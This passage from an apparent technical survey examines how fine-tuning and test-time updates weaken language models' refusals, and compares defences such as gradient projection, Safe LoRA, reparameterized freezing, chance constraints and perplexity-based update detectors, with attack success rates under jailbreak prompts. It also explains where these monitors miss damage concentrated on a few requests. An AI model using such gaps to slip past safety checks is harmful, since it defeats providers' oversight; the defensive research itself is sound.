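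Other experiments show that the basin is much narrower in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (2025) reports that a model could move a long way along the line between its unaligned and aligned versions without losing safety, but only a short way along harmful directions. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the basin was narrower and its edge sharper along the path of Alpaca fine-tuning than in random directions. The basin along the path to an official later version of the same model looked much like the basin in random directions. A tiny movement in the worst direction they could find destroyed every ability they tested.

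Larger models seem to have wider basins in random directions. Peng and colleagues report this, and Chen and colleagues found that the flat region emerged and grew with model size. But the worst direction was equally steep in every model Chen and colleagues tested, so a larger model isn't guaranteed to withstand an update that happens to point that way. In the self-distillation experiments described earlier, the larger Qwen3 models became less safe than the smaller ones.

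Longer pretraining may offset any benefit of a larger model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) finds that it makes a model more sensitive to weight changes of a fixed magnitude. The paper measured general abilities, not refusals, but if refusals behave the same way, an amount of weight change that was safe for an older model could be too large for a newer one that has the same number of parameters but was pretrained for longer.

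The two largest models in the clean-prompt experiment received small doses, which is another reason to doubt that their size protected them. Their one-step nominal dose was about a tenth of Qwen3 8B's, and none of their four runs reached the smallest dose that Qwen3 8B received. All four of Llama3 70B's doses were also smaller than the ones that weakened Llama3 8B's refusals. Llama3 70B may have kept refusing because of its size or because its updates were too small, and a matched-dose test would be needed to tell which.

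## Regularizers, filters and monitoring

Lowering the learning rate reduces an update's benefits along with its damage. A safety-preserving regularizer is meant to limit the damage without losing the benefits, by adding a term or constraint that keeps refusals close to the original model's. Many regularizers exist for ordinary fine-tuning, and most could be added to a test-time update with little change. But several have no effect on the first gradient step, which may be the only step in test-time training.

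### Penalties for leaving the original model

One approach is to keep a set of harmful requests and penalize the updated model for answering them differently from the original. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, use this loss for the purpose:

safety loss = average of KL(p₀‖p) over the safety prompts

Here p₀ is the original model's distribution over outputs and p is the updated model's. Training minimizes the task loss plus ρ times the safety loss. Suppose the original refuses a request 98% of the time. If we count only two outcomes, refusing and complying, the divergence is 0.05 when the updated model refuses 90% of the time and 0.42 when it refuses 60% of the time.

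At the start of an update, the two models are identical, so the divergence is 0. The divergence can't be negative, so this is its minimum and its gradient there is also 0. A one-step update uses only the gradient at the starting weights, so the penalty cannot change it, however large ρ is. The penalty starts to pull the model back only at the second step. In the clean-prompt experiment, single steps did the most damage on average, and this penalty would not have changed any of them.

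The same problem affects penalties on the weights themselves. EATA, a 2022 method for adapting image classifiers at test time, anchors each weight to its original value according to its importance:

penalty = β × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is the Fisher information, estimated by averaging the squared gradient of the model's log-probability for its own prediction. The anchor helped classifiers adapt to corrupted images without losing accuracy on clean ones. To protect refusals, a provider would compute Fᵢ from refusals of harmful requests. It could do this once and store the result, adding very little computation to each query. However, a model that refuses very confidently has small refusal gradients, which make Fᵢ small, so β would have to be large.

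The anchor's gradient is also zero at the original weights, so the penalty does not limit the first step. A system could correct this by including the penalty when it calculates the step size, which moves each weight by η × gradient / (1 + 2ηβFᵢ). In the two-weight example from the section on mechanisms, a step of 0.1 along the sharply curved weight cut the chance of refusal from 98% to 59%. With βF = 50 for that weight, the step would shrink to 0.009 and the chance of refusal would stay at about 98%. This version seems worth testing on language models.

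The penalty on the first answer tokens, from the work of Qi and colleagues on shallow safety alignment, applies to the training answers instead of to separate safety prompts:

loss = −Σ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ × log[p(yₜ)/p₀(yₜ)])

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z), yₜ is the answer's token at position t, and βₜ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. In effect, the formula multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by 2σ(−βₜ × log[p/p₀]). This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks as the token becomes more probable. Once training has made a token 2.7 times as probable, the factor is 0.24 for tokens two to five and 0.95 for later ones. Training therefore soon stops changing the opening of the answer but continues to change the rest.

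With this penalty, as described earlier, fine-tuning on harmless summaries raised the ASR to 3.2% instead of 23.4%. The penalty requires one extra pass of the original model over the training answers. It could protect training on practice puzzles after the first step, but it does not apply to clean-prompt updates, which have no answer tokens in the loss.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, avoid that restriction by using eight fixed safety prompts. They train the model to match the original model's distribution over the first answer token, and also train it on complete refusals. They added the complete refusals because models that were very likely to open with a refusal often did not keep refusing. After fine-tuning on harmful programming examples, one model assigned at least 90% probability to a refusal opening on 32 requests, but produced harmful content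 for 22 of them.

The combined method lowered the average ASR by 72 percentage points compared with unprotected fine-tuning, and beat either part alone in all 15 combinations of model and test. All of the fine-tuning in these tests used harmful data. Guo and colleagues found that after harmless fine-tuning, supplying the opening of a refusal usually restored the refusal, so protecting the opening may work better against harmless updates than it did in these tests.

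### Mixing in refusals

A simpler method adds harmful requests with refusals to the training data:

loss = L_task − ρ × average of log p(refusal | harmful request)

Unlike the penalties above, mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data gives a gradient on the first step, unless the model already refuses with certainty. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on harmless fine-tuning. The harmful score, averaged over three models, rose from 32.5% to 37.4% after ordinary fine-tuning but fell to 26.2% with refusals mixed in. The paper's method, which perturbs the model's activations in safety-related directions during training, lowered the score to 23.1% but took more time per step.

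Mixing refusals into the training data does not always help. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, added refusals equal to 10% of a school mathematics dataset. They measured attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench requests in plain form and in three kinds of jailbreak wording, and counted an attack as successful if the answer did not open with a standard refusal. The table gives the average ASR in percent after training.

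| Model | Mathematics only | With refusals mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.4 | 8.5 |

Each result comes from a single random seed, so the two small rises may be noise. Even so, mixing clearly helped only where ordinary training had left a high ASR.

In a test-time update, a surprising user prompt may have a much larger gradient than the refusal examples and dominate the step. A model that already refuses a request 98% of the time has little left to learn from another refusal, so the refusal's gradient is small. A provider could raise ρ to compensate, but too much weight on refusals could make the model refuse harmless requests. When the task consists of one prompt, mixing in ten refusals of similar length would also make the update take about eleven times as much computation.

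### Removing the conflicting part of the gradient

SafeGrad removes the part of the task gradient that opposes safety. At each step it computes the task gradient g_task and the safety gradient g_safe. If their dot product is negative, it replaces g_task with

g′ = g_task − (g_task · g_safe / |g_safe|²) × g_safe

It then adds ρ × g_safe and takes the step. The length of g_safe cancels out of the correction, so the projection works even when the safety gradient is tiny, which is an advantage over mixing.

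For example, suppose g_task is (4, −3) and g_safe is (1, 2). Their dot product is 4 − 6 = −2, so the gradients conflict. The squared length of g_safe is 5, and the formula gives g′ = (4, −3) + 0.4 × (1, 2) = (4.4, −2.2). This is perpendicular to g_safe, so a plain gradient step using g′ doesn't change the safety loss to first order.

That guarantee does not hold for Adam, whose first step uses only each gradient's sign and moves every weight by about the learning rate. The table gives the first-order change in the safety loss for both kinds of step.

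| Gradient | Value | Plain step | Adam's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | (4, −3) | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| After projection | (4.4, −2.2) | 0 | +0.1 |
| After projection, plus the safety gradient with ρ = 1 | (5.4, −0.2) | −0.5 | +0.1 |

The signs are the same in all three rows, so Adam takes the same step each time and the projection has no effect. Over a long run, Adam's averages reduce this problem. For a one-step update, the system should project Adam's proposed step instead of the gradient.

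Yi and colleagues also use the divergence from the original model as their safety loss. Its gradient is zero before the first update, so that update has no direction to project away. A test-time version would need a different safety loss, such as the ordinary loss on refusals.

The main SafeGrad experiments trained Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples of sentiment classification, 5% to 25% of which were replaced by harmful ones. On average, an automatic classifier flagged 49.4% of the answers to harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% after SafeGrad. Accuracy on the sentiment task fell by only 0.6 percentage points. This is a strong result against contaminated data, but it does not show how much the method helps when the data are harmless.

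Correcting conflicts between the task and safety gradients may help little when the training data is harmless. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.02 between the two gradients on wholly harmless data, which means they were almost perpendicular. The similarity became negative only when the data included harmful examples. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that training Llama-2 on Alpaca moved many layers in a harmful direction, with a similarity above 0.3. *NeuronGuard* (2026) also reports conflicts in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps, and randomly chooses which of the two gradients to correct so that it doesn't always correct the same one.

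These measurements used different definitions of the safety gradient. Yi and colleagues compared the updated model with the original, while Wu and colleagues subtracted the loss on harmful answers from the loss on safe ones. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, a gradient that makes helpful text more likely could look harmful without making refusals less likely. The training data may matter too, since training on general instructions usually weakens refusals more than training on narrow tasks does.

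Even a perfect projection leaves the second-order damage that a sharply curved safety loss can cause.

### Limits on the direction of the update

Safe LoRA and AsFT estimate a safe direction from model weights. They subtract an unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's to get V = W_aligned − W_unaligned, the change in weights from alignment. They then use V to build a matrix C that approximately projects an update onto the directions of that change.

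After training, Safe LoRA replaces an adapter's update ΔW with its projection CΔW in any layer where the two differ too much. It needs no safety prompts, and it can correct even a single step because it works on the finished update. AsFT instead penalizes the part of the update that C removes, adding the term λ|(I − C)ΔW|² during training. The penalty's gradient is zero while ΔW is zero, so AsFT leaves the first step unchanged.

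Kim, Won and colleagues propose changing the coordinates of a model's weights and then freezing selected weights. Suppose, for example, that refusals depend only on the sum of two weights, a + b. Freezing a does not protect refusals, because training can still change b. But if the model stores the sum and the difference instead, freezing the sum protects refusals completely while training can still change the difference.

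For each layer, WSR-Tune collects the activations that enter the layer while the model processes harmful requests paired with refusals. It finds the main directions U in which these activations vary and rewrites the weight matrix as W̃ = WU. It then scores each entry of W̃ by summing the absolute values of its safety gradients over the examples, and freezes the top 10%. Because absolute values don't cancel, an entry can score highly even if its average safety gradient is zero. Projection using the average gradient would miss that entry. Freezing also works from the first step.

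The table compares the LoRA versions of these methods after training on competition mathematics, which contains no harmful data. ASR is a percentage, averaged over plain and jailbreak requests.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: ASR | Llama-3.2-3B: maths accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR | Llama-3.1-8B: maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 8.2 | 24.8 | 5.8 | 25.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 6.3 | 23.0 | 3.9 | 22.0 |
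| AsFT | 7.1 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Reparameterized LoRA | 6.8 | 25.7 | 4.2 | 24.0 |

AsFT gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on the larger model, but the model lost more than three-quarters of its accuracy, which would defeat the purpose of test-time training. Reparameterization kept most of the accuracy, and its ASR was similar to Safe LoRA's. All the gains in safety were small because ordinary LoRA training had reduced it only slightly.

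The value of changing coordinates is uncertain. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, full fine-tuning on school mathematics gave an attack success rate of 20.8%. Freezing the important weights cut this to 9.2% in the original coordinates and 6.9% in the new ones. The difference was much larger in a version of Llama-2-7B that the researchers had safety-tuned themselves, where freezing 10% of the weights gave 34.0% in the original coordinates and 14.7% in the new ones.

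### Limiting how often safety regresses

Erosion tends to be concentrated on a minority of requests, so an update can satisfy a limit on the average refusal loss and still cause serious failures. Suppose the loss falls by 0.1 on 95 safety prompts and rises by 1.5 on the other five. The average falls by 0.02, which is within the limit, but the probability of the desired refusal drops by a factor of 4.5 on those five prompts.

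Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of prompts that regress instead:

share of safety prompts with Δ > τ ≤ α

Δ is the rise in the loss on a prompt's safe answer, τ is the largest acceptable rise and α is the share of exceptions allowed. The method is called chance-constrained fine-tuning. Since a share changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, they replace it with a smooth upper limit:

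average of max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0) ≤ α

If a step is predicted to break this limit, the method makes the smallest correction that keeps the model within it. Otherwise it leaves the step unchanged.

In the main experiments, τ was 0.1, β was 10 and α was 0.05. With these values, the expression inside the maximum simplifies to 10Δ, so the constraint becomes

average of max(Δ, 0) ≤ 0.005

In practice, the method limits an average in which improvements on some prompts cannot offset regressions on others. At most 5% of prompts can regress by more than 0.1, and only if nearly all the others show no regression.

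The table gives the percentage of Qwen-3.5-4B's answers to 700 harmful requests that a classifier flagged after the model trained on sentiment classification. Before this training, the classifier flagged 35.0%.

| Method | 5% harmful examples | 50% harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.5 | 54.6 |
| SafeGrad | 37.7 | 44.5 |
| AsFT | 37.8 | 37.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| Chance constraint | 31.1 | 34.0 |

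The chance constraint did best in both columns. But no run used wholly harmless data, and the 5% column comes closest.

This kind of constraint preserves whatever the reference model does, good or bad. Before the main training, Entesari and Fazlyab gave each model an extra round of safety training, which backfired for two of the three. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of flagged answers from 55.3% to 78.6%. The chance constraint then worked as designed and kept the share between 77.6% and 79.4%, much higher than in the original model.

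### What regularization would cost per query

Chance-constrained fine-tuning roughly doubles the time per step, because each step also needs a gradient from a batch of safety examples. The slowdown would be greater at test time, where the task batch may be a single short prompt.

Resets could remove much of this extra computation. Every update after a reset starts from the same weights, so a provider could compute the safety gradient, the important weights or the matrix C once and reuse them for every query. Building the coordinates for WSR-Tune took 9.5 minutes on one Nvidia B200 GPU, which is trivial when spread over millions of queries. With ordinary LoRA, the safety gradient also depends on the adapter's random starting values, so the provider would have to use the same starting values for every adapter.

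A stored gradient is exact only at the original weights and becomes less accurate with each step. Systems that keep their updates from one query to the next would need to recompute it regularly.

The costs below are estimates based on the formulas, assuming that the provider prepares everything it can in advance.

| Method | Extra work per query | Can change the first step | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
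| Divergence penalty on safety prompts | A training pass over the prompts at each step | No | Ordinary fine-tuning, combined with projection |
| Fisher-weighted anchor | Very little | No | Test-time updates of image classifiers |
| First-token penalty | One pass of the original model over the training answers | No | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| Refusal mixing | A training pass over the added examples | Yes | Ordinary fine-tuning |
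| Projection with a stored refusal gradient | Very little | Yes, if applied to Adam's proposed movement | Ordinary fine-tuning, without storage |
| Safe LoRA | One projection after the update | Yes | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| AsFT | A small matrix calculation at each step | No | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| Reparameterization | A change of coordinates at each step | Yes | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| Chance constraint | A training pass over safety examples at each step | Only near the limit | Ordinary fine-tuning with harmful examples |

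None of these experiments tested a regularizer on test-time updates of a chat model. Reparameterization and Safe LoRA look like the best ones to test first in systems that reset their weights. Both can act on a single step, need little work per query and kept most of the benefit of mathematics training.

### Filtering rewards and repairing the model

In TTRL, a provider can also choose which prompts the model learns from. Khattar and colleagues tried a simple filter for mathematics:

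reward = 1 if the answer matches the majority and the majority answer is a number, otherwise 0

If the majority answer is not a number, every sample gets a reward of 0 and the prompt does not change the weights. This filter needs almost no computation, but the system still has to generate 64 answers before it can discard the prompt.

In one of the three reported runs, which mixed jailbreak prompts into the mathematics problems for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the filter prevented both the usual rise in refusals and the loss of mathematical accuracy. It failed in the other two, which used prompts designed to defeat it.

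The filter would be most relevant here for harmless instructions, which raised ASR by an average of 9 points without it. Most answers to such instructions do not end in a number, so the filter should remove most of their influence, but Khattar and colleagues did not test this. Numbered lists and quantities could let some prompts through, and the filter would also prevent learning on any task whose answers aren't numerical.

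Another option is to repair the model after the update. Shao and colleagues added a short phase of safety training after self-play on coding tasks. Self-play had lowered the 7-billion-weight base model's share of safe answers on 400 HarmBench requests from 64.0% to 59.5%, and the safety training raised it to 62.75%.

The repair recovered 13 of the 18 lost answers, but both the loss and the recovery are small enough that chance could account for much of them. The model was also a base model, with little safety training to restore. Guo and colleagues had more success with a chat model, bringing its attack success rate back to 0% with ten safety examples.

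A repair phase suits systems that keep their updated weights, such as an agent that trains overnight. It would be a poor fit for systems that update before every answer, because each user would have to wait for the repair.

### Checking the updated weights

A provider can also inspect an update before using it. Antonelli and colleagues propose a detector based on perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. They keep a private list of 100 harmful questions, each with a target answer that complies. For each question, they measure how far the update lowers the perplexity of that answer:

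Dᵢ = perplexity before − perplexity after

d = mean of D / standard deviation of D

A positive d means compliant answers have generally become more likely. The detector flags the update when d exceeds a threshold chosen for each model, from 0.56 for Llama3 8B to 0.91 for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

They tested the detector on four models, using five-step LoRA updates on a few examples. The harmful updates used the openings of compliant replies to harmful requests, and the harmless ones used examples from Alpaca or from MATH, a set of competition problems. They set the thresholds on half of the updates and tested the detector on the other half. It caught every harmful update and raised false alarms on at most one in 50 harmless updates for each model.

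This is some evidence that brief harmless updates rarely shift a model strongly towards compliance, even when they use Alpaca, which often weakens refusals in longer training. But the thresholds are set to separate harmless updates from deliberately harmful ones, so they miss smaller shifts. If D is normally distributed, a d of 0.56 means that compliant answers became more probable for 71% of the questions. An update to Llama3 8B could cause a shift of that size without triggering an alarm.

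The score can also miss damage concentrated on a few requests. If perplexity fell by 10 on five of the 100 questions and stayed the same on the others, the mean of D would be 0.5, its standard deviation about 2.2 and d only 0.23. Clean-prompt updates are a particular concern, because much of their damage may be specific to the request the model trained on, which is unlikely to be on the provider's list. Antonelli and colleagues did not test the detector on those updates, and they do not expect it to be sufficient against someone trying to avoid detection.

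The check takes two extra passes over the private questions and a comparison set of 100 mathematics questions. If the provider resets the weights after each query, it could store the results for the original weights and run only one pass per query. That pass may still take longer than a one-step update on a short prompt. A false alarm need not do much harm, because the provider can discard the update and answer with the original weights.

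A simpler check would let the original model begin its answer first and, if it refuses, return the refusal and skip the update. Suppose the original model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time and the updated model complies 40% of the time. The user would get a harmful answer only if both complied, which happens 0.8% of the time if the two samples are independent. The check would take only a few extra tokens for most requests, though it would also preserve the original model's unnecessary refusals. It appears to be untested, and it depends on recognizing a refusal from its opening.

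### Changing the prompt instead of the weights

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, also use gradient steps at the moment of use, but leave the model's weights alone. They adjust the prompt's embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. The aim is to minimize

Φ(X) = h(f(X))

The method adjusts a prompt's embeddings to lower the harm score of the model's answer, which is the highest score that OpenAI's moderation service gives it across 13 categories of harm. In each round, it adds small random changes to the embeddings, generates an answer for each version and estimates which direction lowers the score. It then moves the embeddings in that direction, and stops when the score falls below 0.1 or after ten rounds.

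On 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts, the moderation service flagged 218 answers from Llama 3.1-8B before the adjustment and none afterwards. The number of flagged answers fell to zero for four of the five models, and from 278 to 59 for Gemma 3-1B. The optimization took an average of 12 to 28 seconds per prompt, depending on the model.

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the method adjusts the prompt until a moderation service gives a low score, then uses the same service to measure success. A provider could also reach zero by withholding every flagged answer, with much less computation. Adjusting the prompt, however, may still give the user a useful, harmless reply.

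The method could run after a test-time weight update, since it needs only the embeddings and the finished answer. But Saglam and Kalogerias tested it only on models with their original weights. They found that it works best when the model has strong safety training, so it may be less effective after an update has weakened the model's refusals.
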